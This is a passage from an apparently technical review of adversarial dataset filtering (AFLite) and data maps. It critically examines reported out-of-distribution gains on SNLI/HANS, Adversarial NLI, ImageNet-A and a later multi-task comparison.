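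They repeated the experiment with text. After removing every MultiNLI pair that contained a negation word, they added "never" to the end of 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. They tested the model on neutral and entailment pairs that also ended in "never". Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the added word in training, 55.2% when "never" was added to the 100 easiest contradictions, and 1.0% when it was added to the 100 hardest. Adding the word to the easiest examples lowered accuracy by 12 points, so the paper's claim that easy examples do not contribute to the problem is too strong for this dataset.

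In a third experiment, a network learned to tell men from women in celebrity photographs. Some of the men in the training set wore glasses, but none of the women did. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest examples did not help, even when the researchers removed 97% of the men with glasses. *Better than Balancing* similarly reports that a classifier's reliance on a cue comes disproportionately from specific training examples, and that removing them reduces its bias.

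Mulchandani and Kim did not test AFLite, but their results suggest a problem with the order in which it deletes examples. If the classifiers can use both the cue and the core feature, the most predictable examples are those where both are easy. In the invented dataset, a filter that stopped after 600 deletions could remove all 600 of these and keep the 150 hard examples with a cue, which are the most likely to teach the final model to rely on the cue. An adversary that detects only the cue would not single out the easy examples for deletion.

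Deleting the hardest examples outright works only when the cue is weak or rare, because examples with the cue are then spread evenly from easy to hard. A strong cue makes every example that contains it easier. In the standard version of MultiNLI, almost half of the examples with the cue fall in the easiest quarter of the dataset and only 15% in the hardest quarter. Deleting the hardest examples there would mostly remove examples without the cue, and the model needs those.

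For such datasets, Mulchandani and Kim used labels that record which examples contain the cue, and deleted hard examples only from the groups that contain it. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by 5.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.7 points on MultiNLI. AFLite is attractive mainly because it needs no such labels, and the two-part score is also meant to work without them.

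### What the SNLI filter removed and kept

Le Bras and colleagues print six sentence pairs that AFLite removed from SNLI and six that it kept. Some of the removed pairs have obvious cues. In one, the first sentence describes a woman preparing to run on a treadmill, and the second says she is preparing to sleep on it. In another, the writer copied a sentence about three young men watching tennis and added "because their brother is playing". Others are simply clear, such as "The girl is wearing a hat" after a description of a little girl with a hat. The second sentence shares many words with the first, but it is also a valid inference.

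The kept pairs depend more on knowledge of the world. A man who jumps for a photo in front of a Chinese building is "prepared for his photo" (entailment), but he may or may not have "experience in taking photos" (neutral). Two of the six kept pairs have labels that a reader could reasonably dispute. "A man giving a speech" is labelled neutral after "An older gentleman speaking at a podium", though many people would call it an entailment. A footballer passing the ball is labelled a contradiction of a footballer kicking it towards the goal. Six chosen pairs cannot show how common such labels are.

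Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering with RoBERTa. Le Bras and colleagues calculated these figures from SNLI's existing labels, so the drop means that individual annotators disagreed with the official label more often on the examples that remained.

If the filter kept the same share of development pairs as of training pairs, about 19%, it would have kept roughly 35% of the judgements that disagree with the official label and 16% of those that agree. A disputed judgement would have been about twice as likely to survive. Deleting clear pairs automatically raises the share of disputed ones, so this does not mean the kept labels are wrong, but it does support the researchers' concern that the filter removes genuinely easy examples. The drop should be smaller for the 182,000 pairs they used to train models for out-of-distribution tests, because the filter deleted fewer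 pairs to produce that set.

The filter probably shifts the data towards neutral pairs because contradictions have some of the strongest cues, such as negation and the word "sleeping". A model trained on the filtered pairs may therefore answer "neutral" more often. That would raise its score on a test with many neutral pairs, even if it understood the sentences no better.

### Mapping a dataset during training

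Reading pairs one at a time is slow, so it helps to know where to look. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, place every training example on a map according to how a model's predictions for it change during training. Swayamdipta and Choi also worked on the AFLite paper. The model trains on the whole dataset for E passes, or epochs. After each epoch e, the researchers record p_e(i), the probability that the model gives to the recorded label of example i. Confidence is the average of these probabilities,

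μ_i = (1/E) Σ_e p_e(i),

and variability is their standard deviation,

σ_i = √[(1/E) Σ_e (p_e(i) − μ_i)²].

Three invented examples over six epochs show how this works:

| Probability of the recorded label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Easy-to-learn |
| 0.30, 0.75, 0.20, 0.85, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.26 | Ambiguous |
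| 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Hard-to-learn |

"Ambiguous" refers to the model's changing predictions, and the text itself may be clear. The regions have no sharp boundaries, and in practice the researchers rank all examples by one of the measures and take, say, the top third. Every map has a similar curved outline because a probability is never smaller than its own square, so σ² cannot exceed μ(1 − μ). An example with a confidence of 0.97 can have a variability of at most 0.17, and only examples with intermediate confidence can have high variability.

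Most of SNLI lies in the easy-to-learn region. WINOGRANDE has a similar map but far fewer hard-to-learn examples, perhaps because its creators checked the labels more strictly. On WINOGRANDE, both measures were fairly stable across training runs with different random seeds, with correlations of at least 0.75. The same example can fall in a different region for a different model, so each map is specific to one model.

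The map needs one ordinary training run and no special classifiers. But the model scores the same examples it trains on, so memorisation can raise their confidence scores. AFLite avoids this problem by using held-out predictions. The map also cannot show why an example is easy. The easy-to-learn region contains both examples that have a cue and examples whose core feature is clear, so somebody still has to read a sample or compare the region with a partial-input test.

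### Wrong labels among the hard examples

The hard-to-learn region is a good place to look for labelling errors. In one SNLI pair there, the first sentence describes a group of men driving a blue car and the second is "One woman is driving the blue car", yet the label is entailment. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, found another in which a man is standing next to a woman and the second sentence is "Nobody is standing". The label is neutral, but it should be contradiction. AFLite would probably keep this pair, because "nobody" leads its classifiers to predict contradiction instead of neutral.

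Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the idea by reversing 1% of WINOGRANDE's labels, chosen from the easy-to-learn region to avoid examples that were already mislabeled. After retraining, the model had much lower confidence in the altered labels. A simple classifier using only the confidence score separated altered from unaltered examples perfectly on a balanced test. Real labeling errors are harder to find because many occur in unclear sentences.

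The researchers then applied this classifier to the original data. It flagged about 15,000 SNLI pairs and 31 of about 40,000 WINOGRANDE puzzles. Two of the researchers relabelled samples of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. In SNLI, 76% of the flagged pairs were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. For WINOGRANDE, the figures were 67% and 13%.

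If the 76% rate holds for all the flagged SNLI pairs, about 11,400 of them have a wrong or doubtful label. That is 2% of the training set, the rate assumed in the earlier estimate of how errors build up during filtering. The 4% rate among unflagged pairs would add about 21,000 more, though that rate comes from a sample of only 50. Deleting the flagged examples therefore doesn't remove all the wrong or doubtful labels. When few examples are flagged, deleting them can also make little difference. The researchers saw no large change when they retrained on WINOGRANDE without its flagged puzzles.

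The harm from wrong labels depends partly on how much data remains. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) reports that discarding the highest-scoring examples, which are often noisy or difficult, improved accuracy when the researchers removed 60% of the data but not when they removed 50%. AFLite removed about two thirds of SNLI for its training experiments, so the wrong labels it keeps could do some harm.

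The map also helps with datasets that have only one label per example. On SNLI's development set, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared each annotator's label with the majority of the other four. Agreement was high where the model's confidence was high and often low where confidence was low. Variability added little information about agreement beyond what confidence provided. A low-confidence example is therefore worth showing to several people, even if its recorded label is right.

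### Why a model needs some easy examples

Even if ambiguous examples are the most informative, keeping only the most ambiguous ones can make training fail. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the most ambiguous 50%, 33%, 25%, 17%, 10%, 5% and 1% of WINOGRANDE. The model did well with 25% or more, but with 17% or less it did no better than guessing, even after restarts with different random seeds. Random subsets of the same sizes failed only at 1%, so a lack of data alone does not explain the failure.

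Replacing a tenth of the roughly 6,900 puzzles in the 17% subset with easy-to-learn ones was enough for training to succeed. In-distribution accuracy was then higher than with a random subset of the same size. Replacing more of them eventually lowered accuracy, and on the out-of-distribution test the mixtures matched the random subset or did worse. The easy examples seem to help the model start learning the task rather than help it generalise.

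Training on only the hardest examples can lower accuracy even when the dataset is large. Bishnu and Gondoputro trained DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, on different thirds of SNLI. On SNLI's own test set, it scored 58.6% after training on the hardest third, 82.9% after the easiest, 88.9% after the most ambiguous and 87.9% after a random third. They suspect that mislabelled pairs partly explain the low score on the hardest third. Another possible cause is that many of the hardest pairs contain a cue that suggests the wrong label, so a model trained only on them could learn the opposite association.

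The larger RoBERTa model used by Swayamdipta and colleagues did not have this problem. It scored 91.8% on the same test after training on its own hardest third, slightly above the 91.3% for a random third. They tuned the training settings for each subset, which may explain part of the difference. A subset of hard examples that works for one model can therefore be nearly useless for another.

### AFLite and data maps on the same puzzles

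Swayamdipta and colleagues compared AFLite with selection by data map on WINOGRANDE's unfiltered training set. Each method kept 33% of the puzzles, and RoBERTa then trained on them. The out-of-distribution test was the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older collection of pronoun puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Training data | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
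|---|---|---|
| All puzzles | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random 33% | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| 33% with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| 33% kept by AFLite | 76.8 | 86.6 |
| 33% hard-to-learn | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| 33% most ambiguous | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Both AFLite and the map did better than random selection, and on the out-of-distribution test both did slightly better than training on the full dataset. But that test has only 424 puzzles, so one percentage point is about four puzzles. AFLite scored one point higher than the random third, and the ambiguous third scored one point higher than AFLite. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of test puzzles. The standard error is somewhat smaller for the differences, because all the models answered the same puzzles, but the results still don't establish which of the two methods is better.

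The in-distribution differences are larger. AFLite scores 3.5 points above the random third and 1.9 points below the ambiguous third. But this test is less neutral because WINOGRANDE's creators had already filtered its puzzles with AFLite. Models trained on the harder puzzles may do well partly because the test resembles their training data.

The evidence for selecting ambiguous examples is stronger on QNLI, the question-answering task. Its out-of-distribution test has 5,324 examples, which other researchers made by adding misleading sentences to the original passages. Training on the most ambiguous third of QNLI gave 83.9% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for the full dataset and 78.3% for a random third. Swayamdipta and colleagues did not run AFLite on this task, so the result does not show whether selecting ambiguous examples works better than AFLite.

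The map may have an advantage over AFLite when labels are noisy. AFLite's predictability score resembles confidence in that both are low for examples the model consistently gets wrong, so neither separates a useful hard example from a mislabeled one. Ranking by variability instead leaves out examples whose recorded label the model always assigns a low probability, which include many of the mislabeled ones. It also leaves out some correctly labeled examples that the model never learns.

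### Inspecting a filtered dataset by hand

None of these scores replaces reading the data. A useful inspection needs only a few hundred examples and covers three things:

1. **A sample of both piles.** Draw 100 deleted and 100 kept examples at random, mix them, and hide their labels and which pile they came from. Two people label each one independently and note whether the answer was obvious. A partial-input model that did not train on these examples then predicts their labels, which shows where a cue would have been enough. Together these notes fill in the table of four kinds for each pile.
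2. **Label balance.** Alongside the label and word counts recommended earlier, calculate the score from always choosing the most common label, because a shift such as SNLI's towards neutral raises it.
3. **Annotator agreement.** Where several people labelled the same example, compare each label with the majority of the others, separately for the deleted pile, the kept pile and a random subset as large as the kept pile. Where there is only one label, collect more for the kept examples with the lowest confidence on a data map.

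A sample of 100 examples is enough to detect large problems. If 20% of a pile has some property, the standard error is 4 points, so the rate in the sample will usually fall between 12% and 28%. That is precise enough to distinguish a 2% rate of wrong labels from the 29% rate in the invented dataset, but not to distinguish 2% from 5%.

If many deleted examples are easy and have no detectable cue, the adversary is probably too strong, and a weaker one or a larger target size would keep more of them. If many kept examples are mislabeled, correcting the labels and rerunning the filter is better than deleting those examples from the result, because wrong labels also affect the classifiers that score the other examples. If annotators disagree but the labels look defensible, the filter may have kept the unclear cases, and restoring some clear ones would give the final model a better mix.

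These checks have to happen before the final model trains. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers trained networks on data with a rare cue, deleted the examples that contained it, and continued training for another 70 epochs. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the cue about as much as before. If a problem turns up after training, it is safer to fix the dataset and train again from the original starting point.

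## Measuring out-of-distribution accuracy: the first language and image results

Inspection can expose a badly set filter, but the case for filtering depends on whether the final model does better on data that other people collected differently. Le Bras and colleagues tested this in 2020 with SNLI and ImageNet.

### Why the comparison needs three models

A filtered training set contains different examples from the original, and it also contains fewer of them. To separate the two effects, researchers need three models with the same architecture and training settings. One trains on all the data, one on the filtered set and one on a size-matched random subset. If A, F and R are their accuracies on the same independent test, then

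F − A = (F − R) + (R − A).

F − R measures the effect of choosing examples with the filter instead of at random. R − A measures the effect of having less data, and it is usually negative. F − A is the difference that matters when deciding whether to filter, because the alternative is to keep all the data. It can be negative even when the filter chooses examples far better than chance, because the loss from having less data can be larger than the gain from choosing better examples.

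Le Bras and colleagues trained each SNLI model for three passes through its own data in batches of 92, which took about 18,000 updates on all 550,000 pairs but only about 6,000 on a set of 182,000. R − A therefore includes the effect of shorter training, while F − R compares models trained for the same number of updates.

Each model also has to be trained several times. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. On one category of HANS, the test for reliance on word overlap, they scored from 5% to 55%. Comparing single runs of two models could therefore show a gain or loss of tens of points by chance.

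Le Bras and colleagues cite this result and use five runs for most of their tests. Five may still be too few. If the runs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 9.5 points. Reducing that to 2.5 points would take 72 runs of each model.

Repeated fine-tuning also doesn't measure variation from pretraining. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that two fine-tuned models agree on 88.3% of the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading if they start from the same pretrained BERT, and on 81.9% if they start from separately pretrained BERTs. Le Bras and colleagues used one pretrained RoBERTa throughout, so their standard deviations don't include this variation.

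### What the language tests contain

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS around three rules of thumb that a model could pick up from ordinary NLI data:

| Rule | The first sentence supposedly entails | A pair where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
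| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." |

HANS has ten sentence templates for each of the three rules, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template produces 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments. The dataset has only two labels because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. A model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "non-entailment".

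Models are likely to learn these rules because training data rarely contradict them. In MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could label them correctly using another shallow cue. The four models they trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, labeled nearly every pair in HANS "entailment". Their accuracy was almost perfect on the half of HANS where that label is correct and mostly below 10% on the other half.

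NLI Diagnostics is a much smaller set of handwritten pairs in four categories: world knowledge, logic, word meaning, and predicate-argument structure (roughly, who did what to whom). The 2018 Stress tests come in three groups. Competence tests use antonyms and numbers, distraction tests add an irrelevant phrase, such as "and false is not true" at the end of the second sentence, and noise tests add spelling mistakes.

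Some of these tests are more independent of SNLI than others. The distraction and noise tests alter existing MultiNLI pairs, whose writers worked under instructions much like those for SNLI, so some of SNLI's cues still predict the label there. HANS, by contrast, generates its sentences from templates, so they are free of crowd workers' habits but unlike anything people would normally write.

### The SNLI results

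The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation after each figure. None of the models trained on examples from these tests.

| Test | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 | Filtered minus all | Filtered minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 94.1 ± 3.5 | +5.7 | +37.5 |
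| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 46.3 ± 6.0 | +18.1 | +26.7 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 ± 7.1 | 13.8 ± 2.9 | 38.5 ± 15.2 | +16.8 | +24.7 |
| Diagnostics, knowledge | 51.8 ± 1.6 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 53.9 ± 1.6 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Diagnostics, logic | 57.8 ± 1.7 | 53.9 ± 1.5 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | +0.9 | +4.8 |
| Diagnostics, predicate-argument | 72.6 ± 1.3 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 0.9 | −2.7 | −1.3 |
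| Diagnostics, word meaning | 65.7 ± 1.9 | 65.6 ± 1.7 | 66.5 ± 1.7 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Stress, competence | 77.9 ± 2.5 | 68.4 ± 3.0 | 79.1 ± 1.0 | +1.2 | +10.7 |
| Stress, distraction | 73.5 ± 2.9 | 73.0 ± 3.0 | 72.0 ± 1.8 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Stress, noise | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 79.5 ± 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

At equal size, the filtered pairs were clearly better training data than random ones. They led by 25 to 38 points on HANS, by 10.7 on the competence tests and by 4.8 on logic. The random subset scored higher in three rows. Its leads on predicate-argument structure and distraction were small, but on knowledge it beat the filtered set by 2.5 points and the full dataset by 4.6.

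The gain over the full dataset is much narrower. The average change is +13.5 points on the three HANS tests, +0.3 on the Diagnostics and −0.2 on the Stress tests. Nearly all of the evidence from these tests that filtering SNLI beats keeping all of it therefore comes from HANS.

In the lexical overlap row, cutting SNLI at random lowered accuracy by 31.8 points, and choosing the pairs with AFLite instead raised it by 37.5, for a net gain of 5.7 over the full dataset. Most of the filter's benefit made up for the lost data.

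Some of the HANS gains are also uncertain. The standard error of a difference between two five-run averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/5), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. This gives 3.1 points for the subsequence row, so its gain of 18.1 points is well beyond what chance would explain. For the constituent row it gives 7.5 points, and with so few runs the 95% interval for the gain is about −2 to 35 points. On both rows, the filtered model still gets more than half the pairs wrong.

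Each HANS row covers five templates, so one template can change the row's score by up to 20 points. In the 100 BERT runs by McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%, enough to move the lexical overlap score by 13 points on its own. A gain of 17 or 18 points could therefore come from a large improvement on one template or from small improvements on all five.

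Of the seven differences from the full dataset outside HANS, only the 2.7-point loss on predicate-argument structure clearly exceeds the variation between runs. Le Bras and colleagues write that their filtered models exceed or match the full-data models up to standard deviation, but for this category the gap between the two averages is larger than the sum of their standard deviations. The category has only a few hundred pairs, so the loss amounts to about a dozen of them. The loss is still a difficulty for the claim, because HANS also tests who did what to whom, and a model that had become better at sentence structure in general should improve on both.

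The distraction result is disappointing for a similar reason. Some of those tests add the word "not" to the second sentence without changing the right answer, so filtering should have helped if it had made the model less dependent on negation. Instead, accuracy fell by 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs.

### The half of HANS that was not scored

Le Bras and colleagues scored only the 15,000 HANS pairs that are not entailments, so a program that answered "neutral" to every pair would score 100% on all three rows. AFLite also shifted SNLI towards neutral pairs, so the final model may answer "neutral" more often where it used to answer "entailment", and that alone would raise its HANS scores. This is an inference from the scoring and the label proportions, not a finding of the paper.

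The shift could also be limited to pairs with high word overlap. Gururangan and colleagues counted roughly 16,000 entailment pairs in SNLI in which every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, and about 700 non-entailment pairs with the same property. The pairs that AFLite removed tend to have high overlap. If it deleted most of the 16,000 and kept most of the 700, overlap would stop being a sign of entailment, which is the purpose of filtering. If it deleted too many of the 16,000, overlap would become a sign against entailment, the kind of reversal that Gururangan and colleagues warned about. The score on the non-entailment half would rise in either case.

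Researchers working on other debiasing methods have reported accuracy on both halves, which can move in opposite directions. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) includes a method that gives less weight to training examples that a cue-based model already gets right. On the constituent pairs, it raised accuracy on non-entailments from 20.1% to 50.2% and lowered accuracy on entailments from 99.0% to 90.9%. Averaged over the two halves, accuracy rose 11 points, from 59.6% to 70.6%, compared with 30 points on non-entailments alone.

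A trade-off of that size can be avoided. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports HANS scores for each label, and its method improved results on non-entailments with little loss on entailments. So the AFLite gain may be largely real.

HANS also cannot be used to measure how much a general preference for "neutral" would hurt accuracy on other data, because every word of its second sentences appears in the first. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) grouped NLI pairs by how much their words overlap. With full overlap, BERT was right on 99.7% of entailments and 13.3% of non-entailments. With 20% to 40% overlap, BERT did worse on entailments, getting 64.5% of them right and 95.1% of non-entailments. A model that predicted "neutral" more often would improve on the first group and get worse on the second.

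The other seven rows of the AFLite table are some evidence against a large general shift toward answering "neutral". Such a shift would probably have lowered accuracy on the entailments in the Diagnostics and Stress tests, but most scores on those tests barely moved. A change confined to high-overlap pairs fits the results better, though they don't show whether the model stopped relying on overlap or started treating it as evidence against entailment.

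Testing the same three models on the entailment half of HANS would show whether the gain on non-entailments is a real improvement, and it needs no new data or further training. If accuracy on entailments stayed close to 100%, the model would have learned to distinguish the two kinds of pair. If it fell by as much as accuracy on non-entailments rose, average accuracy over both halves would not have changed. A second control, training on a random subset of 182,000 pairs with the same share of each label as the filtered set, would show whether the label proportions are responsible.

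### Adversarial NLI

This objection applies less to the results on Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool a trained model. Le Bras and colleagues took the models trained on full and filtered SNLI and fine-tuned each on one round's training pairs before testing it on that round. This extra training would probably weaken any unusual preference for one label.

| Accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
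|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI first | 58.5 | 48.3 | 50.1 |
| Filtered SNLI first | 65.1 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| Difference | +6.6 | +0.8 | +2.7 |

With the extra training, however, the results measure how good a starting point each model is, not how well a model trained on SNLI handles unfamiliar data. Without that training, there may be little to compare. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI with a debiasing method, and it scored between 27% and 32% on the three rounds, below the 33% expected from guessing.

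The evidence is also weaker than on HANS. Each figure comes from a single run, because Le Bras and colleagues did not repeat runs that involved further fine-tuning, and there is no random subset for comparison. Each round has only 1,000 or 1,200 test pairs, so the choice of pairs alone gives a difference a standard error of about 2 points. The gain in round 1 is three times that, but the gains in rounds 2 and 3 could be chance. Round 1 also has the fewest training pairs, about 17,000 compared with 45,000 and 100,000, so a better starting point should matter most there.

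### ImageNet-A and how it was made

For images, Le Bras and colleagues used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that ordinary ImageNet classifiers get wrong. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network. They discarded a photograph if either network classified it correctly in any of ten croppings, or gave the right class a probability above 15%. They also capped the number of photographs that produced the same error, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, and then chose clear photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network test and 1,452 after the cap, and the researchers chose 80 of those.

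They estimate that people recognise about 90% of the final images. A newly trained ResNet-50 recognised 2.2%. The networks make errors for many reasons, including relying on colour, texture and backgrounds, such as the feeders that often appear with hummingbirds.

ImageNet-A's photographs come from different sources than ImageNet's, but its makers selected them using an ImageNet-trained network, removing the images it classified easily. AFLite also removes images that such a network classifies easily. A network trained on AFLite-filtered images may do better on ImageNet-A partly because the two sets were selected in similar ways.

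The selection also magnifies small differences between strong networks. Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 image networks in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Those less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images were close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary images from the same 200 classes corresponded to at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

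### The ImageNet results

Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet down to 40% of its images and trained two sizes of EfficientNet from scratch. The table gives their accuracy on ImageNet-A in percent:

| Training data | EfficientNet-B5 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 16.5 | 20.6 |
| Random 40% | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Filtered 40% | 7.2 | 10.4 |

The reported improvement of up to 2% is the difference between the filtered set and the random subset, which was 1.9 points for the larger network. Compared with training on all of ImageNet, filtering cut accuracy by 10.2 points, or about half. In terms of the earlier formula, discarding 60% of the images at random lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, and choosing the remainder with AFLite instead raised it by 1.9. Out of 7,500 photographs, the larger network recognised about 1,545 after training on all of ImageNet, 780 after training on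 the filtered set and 640 after training on the random one.

The 1.9-point gain is too large to attribute to the choice of test images, and the smaller network gained 1.3 points. But the paper gives no standard deviations for these figures, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The paper also gives two different sizes for the filtered set: 40% of ImageNet in the main text, and 640,000 images, or half of ImageNet's 1.28 million, in the appendix. If the appendix is right and the random subset really was 40%, the filtered set was a quarter larger than the random one, and some of its advantage would come from having more data.

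Taori and colleagues supply a better way to judge such a gain. They observe that networks with higher accuracy on ordinary images usually also do better on unfamiliar ones, so a higher score on a difficult test may just mean a better classifier. They fit a curve β that predicts a network's accuracy on the new test from its accuracy on the ordinary one. A network f then has an effective robustness of

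ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its ordinary accuracy and acc₂ its accuracy on the new test. They also define relative robustness, which is simply how much acc₂ changes when a method is applied to a network. A useful method should improve both, because a method can raise ρ while making the network worse on both tests.

AFLite's relative robustness is −10.2 points compared with training on all of ImageNet. Its effective robustness is unknown because Le Bras and colleagues report the filtered network's accuracy only on a filtered validation set (63.5%), not on the ordinary one. The network trained on the random 40% scored 78.8% on ordinary images. If the filtered network scored lower than that, as it may well have after training without the easiest images, then it did better on ImageNet-A than expected from its ordinary accuracy. If it scored higher, the 1.9 points could be a side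 effect of a slightly better classifier.

Even a change in network size can produce such a difference. After training on the random 40%, the larger and smaller EfficientNets had almost the same ordinary accuracy, 78.8% and 78.6%, but the larger one scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet-A, a bigger gain than filtering produced.

### Whether pretraining explains the difference

Le Bras and colleagues attribute the weaker image results mainly to pretraining. RoBERTa had already been trained on text, so it could learn the task from relatively few pairs, whereas EfficientNet started from random weights. They add that ImageNet's many classes and unevenly distributed data make it harder to find a small subset that generalises well.

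Other evidence supports the idea that image networks need the data. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 2.2% to 11.4%. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that improved robustness on several natural tests, though some networks trained on 100 times more data than usual gained nothing. When they trained on random subsets of ImageNet, from a half to a thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell. On a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, it fell only as much as the drop in ordinary accuracy would predict, so effective robustness did not change.

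Pretraining probably explains why RoBERTa lost so little on the Diagnostics and Stress tests after two thirds of its training pairs were removed. It cannot explain why the gains are concentrated in HANS, since RoBERTa had the same pretraining in all ten rows of the table. A likelier explanation is that the filter matched the test, because HANS targets word overlap and the SNLI filter removed many pairs with high overlap. ImageNet-A has no such single target, so removing one family of easy images can correct only some of the errors. If so, a language test without a dominant cue should show as little benefit as the images did, and the Diagnostics and Stress results are consistent with that.

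To separate the two explanations, one could take an image network pretrained on a large collection other than ImageNet and fine-tune copies of it on all of ImageNet, on the filtered set, and on a random subset of the same size. Each copy would then be tested on ImageNet-A and on images that weren't chosen because a model misclassified them. If pretraining is the explanation, using the random subset instead of all of ImageNet should lower accuracy by much less than 12 points, and the filtered set should give accuracy close to or above that of the full dataset.

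## Whether the gains hold on other tasks

Filtering SNLI produced large gains on HANS and little change on other language tests, while filtering ImageNet lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A compared with training on all the images. *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) tested filtering on more tasks and compared it with three other ways of helping a model generalise.

### Four remedies on three tasks

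For each task, the researchers trained one model on an unchanged source dataset and four others with one change each. The first added other datasets for the same task. The second used augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. The third used a debiasing method, which keeps the examples but changes how the model learns from them. The fourth used AFLite, set to keep 10% of the data.

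The source datasets were SNLI for NLI, Natural Questions for question answering, and 10,000 images from MNIST for recognising handwritten digits. In the question-answering task, the model marks the words in a passage that answer a question. The out-of-distribution tests were the ten NLI tests that Le Bras and colleagues had used, six other question-answering datasets, and three other sets of digits, including coloured digits and photographed house numbers.

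The table gives accuracy in percent. For question answering, accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. "In" is accuracy on the in-distribution test, and "out" is the average accuracy over the out-of-distribution tests.

| Training | NLI, in | NLI, out | Questions, in | Questions, out | Digits, in | Digits, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source dataset only | 89.6 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 32.9 | 98.4 | 46.0 |
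| Additional datasets | 87.8 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 42.7 | 98.5 | 47.4 |
| Augmentation | 87.2 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 99.3 | 53.2 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 34.3 | 98.9 | 68.7 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.8 | 49.6 | 21.4 | 95.3 | 33.7 |

Filtering has the best out-of-distribution average on NLI and by far the worst on the other two tasks. It lowered accuracy by 8 to 18 points on all six question-answering tests and by 7 to 18 points on all three digit tests. The paper gives no standard deviations, but losses this large on all nine tests are unlikely to be due to chance.

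### The NLI figures are not a replication

The good NLI result appears to come from the 2020 paper by Le Bras and colleagues. All ten out-of-distribution scores for the unfiltered model are identical to those in that paper, and so are nine of the ten for the filtered model. The tenth, for predicate-argument structure, is 68.9 instead of 69.9. New training runs would be unlikely to match so closely, since the 2020 scores on one part of HANS had a standard deviation of 15 points. The table's footnote gives no source for the figures.

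The filtered model's in-distribution score of 62.6% is the score RoBERTa got on SNLI in 2020 after the strongest filter had removed the easy pairs from both the training and test data. The other models' scores are for the ordinary test, so the apparent fall from 89.6% to 62.6% compares results from two different tests.

Another result in the same study supports this reading. Gokhale and colleagues tested the models on six altered versions of the SNLI test pairs. The filtered model scored above 62.6% on three of them and reached 72.3% on the mildest, which lowered the unfiltered model's score by only 0.2 points. A model rarely does much better on altered pairs than on the originals, so the filtered model probably scored about 72% on the ordinary test.

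The copied figures also make the comparison between tasks uneven. The researchers conclude that removing 90% of the data helped on NLI and hurt on the other two tasks, but the 2020 scores came from a model trained on 182,000 SNLI pairs, a third of the dataset. A model trained on a tenth of SNLI might have lost accuracy too.

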